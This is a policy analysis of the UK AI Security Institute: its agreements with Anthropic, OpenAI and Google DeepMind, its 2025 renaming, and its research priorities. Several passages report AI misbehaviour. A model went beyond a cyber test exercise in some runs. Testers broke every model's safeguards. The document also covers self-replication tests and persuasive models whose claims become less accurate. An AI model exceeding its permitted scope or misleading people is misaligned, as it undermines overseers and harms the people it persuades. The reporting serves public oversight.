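Kyle announced the agreement together with the institute's new name. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, DSIT credited the deal to its new Sovereign AI unit, which Clifford had proposed for partnerships with AI companies. So the unit responsible for winning business from Anthropic had negotiated an agreement that also covered Anthropic's cooperation with DSIT's testers. DSIT said it would seek more such agreements to raise productivity and growth.

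### The agreement with OpenAI, July 2025

Kyle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the second memorandum on 21 July 2025. OpenAI (2025) said the memorandum was meant to speed up AI adoption and help deliver the Action Plan.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) was more ambitious about public services than the Anthropic agreement. DSIT and OpenAI would look for uses of advanced AI across government and business, possibly in justice, defence, security and education. OpenAI would also explore ways to help build the infrastructure in the Action Plan, perhaps by taking part in AI Growth Zones. DSIT added in *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* that the company planned to enlarge its London office.

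On testing, OpenAI and the government agreed to improve the government's understanding of AI's capabilities and security risks. This "may include" joint safety research and a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. DSIT's press release was more definite, announcing that OpenAI would share more technical information.

Kyle's department signed its partnership with OpenAI in the same month that the company released ChatGPT Agent, and shortly before it released GPT-5. While some of his officials were negotiating the terms, others at the institute were trying to get around OpenAI's safeguards. There is no sign that the negotiations affected the tests, but it would have been awkward for Kyle if the testers had found a serious flaw that OpenAI could not repair in time.

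### The agreement with Google DeepMind, December 2025

Kendall and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed the third memorandum, which DSIT published on 11 December 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most detailed of the three. Its 36-month term is still running, although the department that signed it no longer exists.

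Google DeepMind and its sister company Google Cloud would explore a "Gemini for Government" service for departments, based on Google's Gemini models. DeepMind would also try to adapt Gemini to England's national curriculum. A pilot in Northern Ireland had saved teachers an average of ten hours a week, according to IT Pro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*. British scientists would get priority access to the company's research tools.

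The promise on testing was firmer than in the earlier agreements. Google DeepMind would give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and share more information about their abilities, including signs that AI progress was speeding up. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a further memorandum on safety research and called it an important part of the company's broader collaboration with the British government. According to IT Pro, the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two would publish joint reports.

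DSIT seems to have obtained better terms for its testers over the year, at least on paper, and this is the best evidence that linking testing with promotion helped the institute. The department could offer companies customers, publicity and help with building sites, so it had more to bargain with than a small research body would have had alone. But a dispute over a test could damage the rest of the relationship, which gives both sides a reason to avoid disputes.

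Google DeepMind also agreed to support the technology deal that Britain and the United States had reached earlier in 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* lists cooperation between the institute and its American counterpart alongside the promotion of AI exports. The two testing bodies were to pursue a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". When it announced the Google DeepMind agreement, the UK government (2025) said the deal with Washington had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone.

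### Anthropic as supplier, investor and test subject

After working with Anthropic under the memorandum, DSIT chose the company to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. Anthropic said the assistant would first help people find work and training. It would run on Claude and guide users through official processes as well as answer their questions. Anthropic called the project one of the first major outcomes of the memorandum and said it was excited to help deliver the Action Plan.

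The memorandum did not prejudice future purchasing decisions, so Anthropic had no formal right to the work. Its advantage was that it had discussed with officials what they needed. This is common when governments buy new technology and does not show that DSIT broke any rule. But DSIT came to have a stake in Claude's reputation because it was preparing to offer Claude to the public.

Anthropic mattered more for what it might invest than for anything it had promised in the memorandum, since a company can have more influence over a minister before it decides where to invest than afterwards. Clifford had already counted Anthropic's London office among Britain's strengths in AI. The memorandum's references to infrastructure and to help for British start-ups gave ministers hope of more, but it did not commit the company to spending a specific amount or creating a specific number of jobs.

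The institute tested Anthropic's models throughout this period and published its report on the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the model had gone beyond the exercise in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was normal in its cyber tests at the time, and has since changed the practice.

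About a month after that report, Mythos 5.1 went to American organisations but not to the institute. The White House request is a more likely explanation than Anthropic punishing the institute for bad publicity, because the request also covered OpenAI, which had no part in the incident. Anthropic and the institute also went on cooperating, and both published separate investigations of the incident on 23 October.

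By then DSIT no longer existed. If the incident had happened a few months earlier, one minister, the technology secretary, would have been responsible for the body reporting it and for a planned public service built on the same company's technology, while also trying to attract that company's investment.

### The charge of dependence and the government's reply

Critics of the agreements have mostly worried about public services and regulation rather than the institute. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators who came to depend on OpenAI's tools would be more inclined to favour the company in policy decisions. DESIblitz (2025) reported that critics had called an earlier agreement with Google, in July 2025, "dangerously naive". They feared it would make the public sector too reliant on private technology companies and make those companies harder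 to regulate.

By July 2025, OpenAI's models ran several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant. One of them, Consult, sorted public responses to government consultations, although officials still made the important decisions. If DSIT had held its promised consultation on a frontier AI law, it could have used an OpenAI model to sort the replies, including those about OpenAI.

The government's formal reply is in the terms of the agreements. All three are voluntary, and none prejudices future purchasing. The Google DeepMind memorandum also states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in future competitions, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest over purchasing. Kyle also defended the partnerships as a source of influence. He argued that Britain needed companies like OpenAI to have a leading part in AI, and that the agreement would give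 the country "agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward".

These terms offer some protection against dependence on a single supplier. Engadget noted that the OpenAI agreement left the government free to take a rival offer from Anthropic, and DSIT later chose Anthropic for GOV.UK. Departments can switch to Claude if OpenAI raises its prices, but competition doesn't help the institute if OpenAI withholds its next model, because the institute can't learn about that model by testing Claude. The conflict-of-interest clause also fails to protect testing, since it covers only purchasing.

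### Whether anyone softened a finding

No public evidence shows that a minister, an official or a company softened any of the institute's findings to protect the growth plan or an agreement. The institute published the Mythos 5 report even though Anthropic was a government partner, and in November 2026 it said publicly that current safety methods had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported. But it did both after Burnham had announced the end of DSIT.

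The 2025 work on OpenAI's safeguards dates from the period when Kyle and Kendall were signing agreements. OpenAI publicly described how the institute had probed its systems and how the company had strengthened them in response. Computer security teams normally repair a weakness before discussing it, and a detailed account of an unrepaired one could be dangerous. Still, a company that describes a test of its own systems can choose what to emphasise. The joint reports planned with Google DeepMind raise a similar problem, since co-authors have to agree on the wording. This matters little for a paper on basic research, but much more for an evaluation of one of the company's products.

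Companies may also restrict what other evaluators publish. On 30 November 2026, Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne did not say the evaluator was the institute, and a company may have sound security reasons for redactions. Burnham had just proposed that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. They would see more than outsiders do, but they would still need an agreement on who decides what they can publish.

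## The change of name from Safety to Security in February 2025

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and redefined what its scientists should study. He explained the decision on 14 February in a speech at the Munich Security Conference and in a DSIT press release, which also announced the Anthropic agreement. On 24 February he explained it again in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. The differences between these accounts matter because no law or charter set out the institute's remit.

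### What Kyle added and what he ruled out

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The UK government gave fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of such misuse, and the team was to look for ways to stop people using AI to make abuse images. The team's job was research, and Kyle gave it no powers of investigation.

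The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, on scientific capabilities with both peaceful and military uses. Its other partners would include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. These links were not entirely new. In 2023 DSIT had already said the institute would draw on defence and national security expertise, and Kyle told Onwurah that it would "continue" to work closely with partners across government.

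In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also announced an order for the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Earlier in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as an example of how suddenly innovation can happen, so he was probably thinking of Chinese models. He said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. This made secrecy the rule for these tests, whereas DSIT had promised in 2023 to make the institute's work "available to the world", except for anything unsafe to share.

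Kyle ruled out work by the institute on bias and freedom of speech. He told the conference that its staff were scientists and that it was not for them to decide what counted as bias or discrimination. Meyer (2025) asked the government who would monitor bias instead, but had no reply by the time *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* was published. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle said that other parts of DSIT would deal with bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which paid for new ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

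The challenge was nearly over. On 1 July 2025 Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, told Parliament that it had "recently concluded" after providing just over £465,000 for projects in four sectors. That was about 0.7% of the institute's annual budget. The assurance work continued, but Kyle had described it as a way to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. He did not say who would check new frontier models for bias.

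The table compares Kyle's four accounts.

| | Existing work | Bias and freedom of speech | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 14 February | New name fits what most people would expect of the institute | Scientists are not looking into them | Would be "catastrophic" |
| Press release, 14 February | "won't change" | Institute "will not focus on" them | No mention |
| Written statement, 24 February | Name reflects priorities staff "have always focused on" | Work "does not centre on" them | Danger may come from the models themselves |
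| Letter, 24 February | Name "better reflects" the focus on serious risks | Institute "will not focus on" them | Danger may come from the models themselves |

The written statement had the softest wording on bias. In it, Kyle said only that the work did not centre on bias, which would still allow some work on the subject, whereas "will not focus on" sounds more like an instruction to stop.

### Whether the work stayed the same

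Kyle's claim that the work "won't change" is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made effects on society one of four areas for early tests, with examples including biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. It also suggested the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias. When Rishi Sunak launched the institute, the UK government said the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The institute acted on at least part of this. Meyer reported that it had invited grant applications on topics such as AI manipulating public opinion, or reinforcing bias in transport and emergency services.

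In Kyle's defence, DSIT had written only that early tests would "likely" cover these areas, and it allowed the institute to adjust its activities within its overall mission, so dropping one area broke no firm promise. It was still a change, and DSIT had expected the list to grow.

The claim that the institute simply carried on as before is also wrong about what Kyle added. The founding paper covered AI's usefulness to cyber-criminals but did not mention fraud or child abuse images. He added a team for these crimes and an order to test foreign models.

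Kyle's claim is better supported if he meant that the institute would keep testing models for the most dangerous abilities. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. Even Ayesha Bhatti, who criticised the renaming in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), agreed that the institute had always dealt mainly with extreme risks such as biological weapons. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes innovation, published her statement.

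The institute's website also changed its stated reasons for testing models. According to a Politico report quoted in *The AI Security era has begun*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, "societal resilience" replaced "societal impacts", and keeping the public "safe and secure" replaced "public accountability". The site also dropped references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. Removing "public accountability" matters for a body inside a department that courts AI companies, because accountability implies that the public is entitled to know what the tests found.

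The new name didn't fit the founding paper's definitions either. DSIT had defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including psychological, social and economic harms. It had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack and theft, but Kyle was using "security" to mean protecting the country and its citizens from serious threats.

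The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explained that security usually implies an adversary, whereas safety also covers things that can fail without one, such as aircraft. The new name therefore fits some of the institute's work better than the rest. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is clearly a security problem, but most people would call a model that deceives its own operators a safety problem, because it has no human attacker behind it. The Center concluded that the institute would now limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, which it compared to worrying about who was flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane was safe.

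Kyle's speech contradicts that conclusion. He told the conference that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs", and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. But the press release did not mention this risk, which probably misled some who relied on it. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the danger of AI "running amok". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats. Hogarth said more clearly, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that the institute still took the risk of losing control seriously. The chief scientist's farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), shows that work on loss of control continued.

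### A decision by announcement

Kyle changed the institute's name and remit by announcing the change in Munich, where he said, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute". He needed no vote because the institute was a directorate of his own department.

DSIT had presented the founding paper to Parliament in November 2023 as a command paper. Parliament did not have to approve the paper, so Kyle could depart from it without Parliament's consent. DSIT did not revise the paper to match his decision, and the version on the government's website, dated January 2024, still lists bias among the subjects for testing. Anyone who wanted to know the institute's remit after February 2025 had to reconcile that paper with Kyle's four accounts.

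If an Act of Parliament had required the institute to study effects on society, Kyle would normally have had to ask Parliament to amend the Act. An independent board could not have overruled an Act or a minister's lawful decision, but it could have asked for reasons and insisted on a written remit.

There is no public evidence that Kyle consulted Parliament beforehand, and journalists knew about the change before MPs got formal notice. Axios (2025) reported the new name from unnamed sources the day before the speech, and soon added a statement from Kyle. Both Houses received the written statement on 24 February. The Commons was in recess for most of the time between the speech and the written statement, which explains much of the delay, but Kyle could have written to Onwurah before he left for Munich. His letter told her what he had done and did not ask for her committee's view. The Science,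 Innovation and Technology Committee published it on 12 March, almost four weeks after the speech.

Conservative ministers had also set up the institute by announcement, which Sunak made on 26 October 2023. A week later, on the day DSIT published the founding paper, Donelan wrote to a Lords committee as technology secretary (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute's predecessor, the taskforce, had changed names too. A committee chair remarked on its "continual name changes", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

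Less is known about the staff. Hogarth, the institute's chair, must have known about the change in advance, because he provided a supportive quotation for the press release. He may have suggested it, accepted it or argued against it in private. Kyle did not mention consulting the researchers in any of his four accounts.

### The critics and their opponents

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. His warning is a strong objection because the government itself believes that people must trust AI before they will use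 it. Bias also matters more than biological weapons to someone whom an automated system has wrongly refused a benefit.

Transformer defended the narrower remit, arguing that combining AI ethics with catastrophic risk had made progress on catastrophic risk harder, since Republicans in the United States would block a whole package over one part they disliked. It accepted that bias was very important but thought the subject politically hopeless for now. This is a good argument for giving the two jobs to different bodies, but it would have answered Birtwistle better if Kyle had given the work on bias to a body with the money and expertise to test frontier models.

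Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Khlaaf (2025) pointed out that such models have weaknesses, and that an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate these risks, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear systems before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

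Kyle had announced only that the laboratory would help assess what models could do, which differs from preparing them for military use. The institute does not certify systems as safe, but a military buyer might still treat a completed test as approval. Khlaaf's point about insulation was harder to answer because Kyle had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day.

Bhatti complained that Kyle had not moved far enough towards promoting AI, and argued that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less concerned about the name. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," Carson said in a statement published by MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

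### Why ministers changed the name

Kyle said the new name described the institute better. His explanation has some merit, since much of the institute's work concerned weapons and cyber-attacks, but it doesn't account for the list of subjects that the institute will avoid. Officials also continued to use the word "safety". In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that advancing "the scientific field of AI safety" would give Britain better evidence about AI.

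Many observers thought the change was aimed mainly at Washington. At an AI summit in Paris that week, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He also warned that excessive regulation could stifle the industry, according to Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented the new name as part of a British effort to align with the United States. Transformer called the change mainly an attempt to "suck up to Trump", but welcomed it.

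Kyle's mention of freedom of speech is the best evidence for this view. The founding paper did not cover freedom of speech, and the nearest subjects in it were disinformation and manipulation. Kyle had little reason to assure a British audience that his scientists were not doing something DSIT had never asked them to do. The assurance makes more sense if he was addressing Americans who associated AI safety with censorship. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made that association when he took "safety" out of the American institute's name in June 2025, complaining in a statement reported by FedScoop that "censorship and regulations" had gone on under the guise of national security.

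The timing is weaker evidence of American influence than it looks. Vance's Paris speech probably did not prompt the decision, because Axios had learned the new name within two days of it, and DSIT could hardly have arranged a new team, a partnership with the defence laboratory and an agreement with Anthropic in that time. A security conference was also an obvious place to launch a security institute, whoever was in the White House. However, ministers had known since November 2024 that Donald Trump would be president.

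Britain also had its own reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. CSIS, an American foreign policy think tank, judged that the British and American governments had refused for "very different reasons". Britain complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Transformer reported that, a few days before Munich, Kyle had also told The Times that Labour would make testing before release compulsory and that he was confident Trump would not object. He would probably not have said this if he cared only about pleasing Washington. But ministers then put off the necessary law, and anonymous Labour sources said they did so to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

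The evidence that the change was a concession to growth comes mostly from Kyle's language. The press release had "unleash growth" in its title, and Kyle called the changes a "logical next step" that would help to grow the economy. In Munich he promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access". The institute had never had the power to block market access, and Kyle was telling companies that he did not intend to give it that power.

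If the renaming was a concession, though, it gave the frontier companies little. Kyle kept the work most likely to embarrass them. He announced in the same speech that safeguards had failed in every model the institute had tested and were not good enough to prevent harm. Bhatti's disappointment also suggests that the companies gained little. Kyle did not turn the institute into a promoter of AI, as a minister who put growth above everything else could have done.

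He may also have wanted to protect the institute. It is harder for a government to cut a body that works on terrorism and child abuse than one whose opponents think it polices opinions. The new partnerships also gave the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence reasons to defend the institute. Transformer suggested that the government hoped to make the work less politically divisive.

The American institute's troubles show what Britain may have feared. Less than a week after Kyle's speech, Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, and that the institute seemed "effectively done for". The reports came too late to have caused Kyle's decision, but the hostility behind the planned dismissals was already obvious. The American institute survived, and FedScoop judged that its main role was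 much the same under its new name. Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept a body to test AI models.

No published document records ministers discussing a wish to protect the institute, though they would have had little reason to publicise one. The most likely explanation is that Kyle wanted to keep the testing and make it easier to defend in both Washington and Britain. Work on bias was the easiest part to give up, because he considered it secondary and it was the most likely to offend the new American administration.

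## What the institute studied before and after, and what explains the difference

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, DSIT said its work "won't change". That was broadly true of its main work, as the institute kept testing whether models could help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and expanded its research on loss of control. But it also began studying crime, narrowed its research on society and stopped listing bias as a subject. The spread of more capable models explains much of the expansion, but the decision to drop bias was a minister's.

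### From the founding paper to the research agenda

In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had ambitious plans to study AI's effects on society. Some tests would take place after a model's release, using records of how people used it and reports of what went wrong. They would build on work by groups such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

In April 2024, while Rishi Sunak was still prime minister, the institute tested publicly available models in four areas, according to its *Fourth progress report*: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. It did not test for effects on society, although these had been one of DSIT's four priorities. So the institute was concentrating on dangerous abilities at least ten months before its name changed.

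The institute set out its new priorities in *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025. It chose risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI made worse, and that a government body was well placed to reduce. Six areas met these criteria: cyber misuse, "dual-use science" (chiefly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Separate teams worked on remedies, including safeguards, control and alignment.

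Bias and discrimination were not on the list, and privacy was no longer a separate subject. Societal resilience, which was new in 2025, covered people relying too heavily on AI, job losses that threatened economic stability, and failures in essential services that had come to depend on AI. Human influence covered persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots.

| Theme | Founding paper, 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Trends Report, December 2025 | Blog, January to October 2026 |
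|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Present | Renamed; details withheld | Present | Present |
| Loss of human control | Present | Renamed "autonomous systems" | Present | Present |
| Alignment | Only as research on "safer AI systems" | Present, with its own team | Reduced; no section of its own | Present |
| Effects on society | Present | Renamed and reduced | Present, still reduced | Present, still reduced |
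| Bias and discrimination | Present | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Crime | Only cyber-crime | Present and wider | Gone | Present |

When the institute was renamed, its website also replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", but the Trends Report returned to "societal impacts" as a heading ten months later.

### What the blog posts were about

The AI Security Institute's blog, which carried 97 posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026, is a rough guide to how the institute divided its public work. The table below counts each post once, by the main subject of its title and summary. Posts about grants count under the subject the money was for. General tests of a new model, testing tools, partnerships and staff news count as "other". Undated posts are assigned to a year by their place in the list.

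| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks and defence | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Effects on society and human influence | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bias and discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 |

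Another reader might classify a few of these posts differently, but the growth in posts on cyber and loss of control would remain, as would the zeros for bias. Those zeros begin in 2024, a year before Kyle ruled the subject out, so he may have ended a plan more than a working programme. The institute had, however, invited grant applications on bias in transport and emergency services.

The number of posts is also a poor measure of effort. The institute tested models' cyber abilities throughout 2025 without devoting a post to them, and some of its work on weapons will never be public. The count excludes research papers that had no post of their own.

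### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute shared its results mainly with government and AI companies for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it compiled the results from those two years of testing in a public report, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Several findings were uncomfortable for developers. The testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, using methods that worked on many kinds of forbidden request. This took an expert ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards had improved much more against biological misuse than in other areas, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

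The institute also ran simplified tests of some of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. The best models succeeded in less than 5% of these tests in early 2023 and in more than 60% by the summer of 2025. The institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself in this way unprompted.

In its work on AI's effects on society, the institute reported a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the previous year. It also compared chatbots with internet searches as sources of political information. Both improved people's knowledge by almost the same amount. This result was favourable to AI companies, though the institute noted that other studies had found different results.

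The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable but added that "huge strides are being made". That phrase fairly describes the best safeguards but overstates progress on the others.

The institute left out the names of companies and models, saying it wanted to show trends rather than compare products. Readers could learn that basic, widely known tricks worked on some recent systems while others resisted attack for many hours, but not which systems these were. This is defensible, since a ranking of the easiest models to break would help criminals, but it also spared the companies with the weakest safeguards embarrassment and left their customers unable to choose a better-protected product.

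### Experiments on political persuasion

The institute did name models in its research on persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Several of the researchers worked at the institute. Participants rated a political statement, had a text conversation with an AI model, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

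A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point. In the one experiment with a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

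The researchers also trained a system to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. So a campaign or a foreign government would not need a frontier company's cooperation to build a persuasive chatbot. The team then checked 466,769 claims the models had made and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

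The institute published the results again in the Trends Report, replacing some of the models' names with letters. It also simplified one finding, stating that larger models were more persuasive whether or not companies had trained them by their own private methods. In the July 2025 version of the paper, the researchers had found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among the companies' own models. The simplification made AI look more dangerous, the opposite of what one would expect from a department trying to reassure the public.

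The work continued with *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' performance, but their disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

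Kyle had said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, which could have ruled out research on political persuasion, but the institute still did this research.

### How fast cyber abilities grew and spread

The institute measures progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It works out how long each task would take a human expert, using timed attempts for more than a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the others. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

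In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The revision raised the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

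The estimate does not depend much on any single model, since leaving one out gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI, implied a similar rate for software tasks. But the institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so its test was becoming too easy to measure the best models. The institute also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, which kept the results comparable but understated what the models could do. The tests did not measure how the models would fare against a well-defended company, because the practice targets had no security staff trying to stop them.

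The institute also studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Their developers cannot withdraw them or watch how people use them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of these models with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

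That gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before a new ability becomes available to anyone, with few working safeguards. Price matters too. One full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

When Kyle ordered the institute to test models from any country, he said the government could not discuss the results publicly. By July 2026 the government was discussing such results publicly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it well behind the best models at cyber tasks.

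### Grants for alignment research

The institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, in July 2025. In February 2026 it funded 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications from 42 countries. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

In one project, a group of economists was studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, was building a system designed to make its reasoning easier to inspect. Physicists at Stanford were looking for ways to make training results more predictable.

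Some of the money came from companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic also contributed. The money went to outside researchers, not to the institute's testers. Still, Khlaaf had called for evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry, and this was another such partnership. It also increased funding for a subject that most companies neglect when racing to release products.

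In February the institute promised to open another round of its fund, *The Alignment Project*, that summer. By August, the institute was saying on the project's website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason.

### Did the growth programme shape the research?

In its agenda, the institute said it had adjusted the programme as AI and its risks changed, and to reflect the priorities of the British government and other countries. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the mission had "sharpened and accelerated". Neither statement shows how much weight the government's priorities carried, one of the largest of which was the growth programme.

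If the growth programme had driven the changes, the institute would probably have dropped the work that companies found most awkward and done more to encourage the use of AI. There is some evidence that it did more to encourage use. The agenda opens with AI's place in the government's plan for growth, and in February 2026 the institute published a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raised workers' productivity. The study was one of the institute's 41 posts that year.

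Contrary to the prediction, the institute did not avoid awkward work. While it was still part of DSIT, it reported that it could break every system's safeguards, examined named Anthropic models for signs that they might act against their users' wishes, and published an automated method of defeating the best-defended systems. It also kept job losses on its list of risks, though a minister promoting AI might have preferred to avoid the subject. A department that had simply captured the institute for the companies would not have allowed this work.

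Influence over what the institute studies is harder to rule out than interference with its findings. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI talk openly about catastrophic risks and invite the institute to look for them. A finding on such risks may embarrass a company, but it falls within a subject the company already accepts. Suppose the government bought an AI tool from a company it was courting, and the tool treated some benefit claimants unfairly. The government and the company would both have reason to avoid an investigation, and without one there would be no report to suppress or soften.

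Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 97 posts is about testing an AI tool used in British public services. When the institute studied AI in critical sectors for the Trends Report, its published example was finance. The institute may have avoided a sensitive subject. It may equally have left such checks to the departments using the tools, or its scientists may have been more interested in frontier models. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

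### The turn to national security

A turn to national security should have produced more work on cyber-attacks, weapons and crime, less work on everything else, and more secrecy. The institute's work on cyber-attacks fits this well. By October 2026 the AI Security Institute described its testing on the front page of its website as evaluating risks to "national security and public safety". The 2025 agenda left out all details of the work on chemistry and biology.

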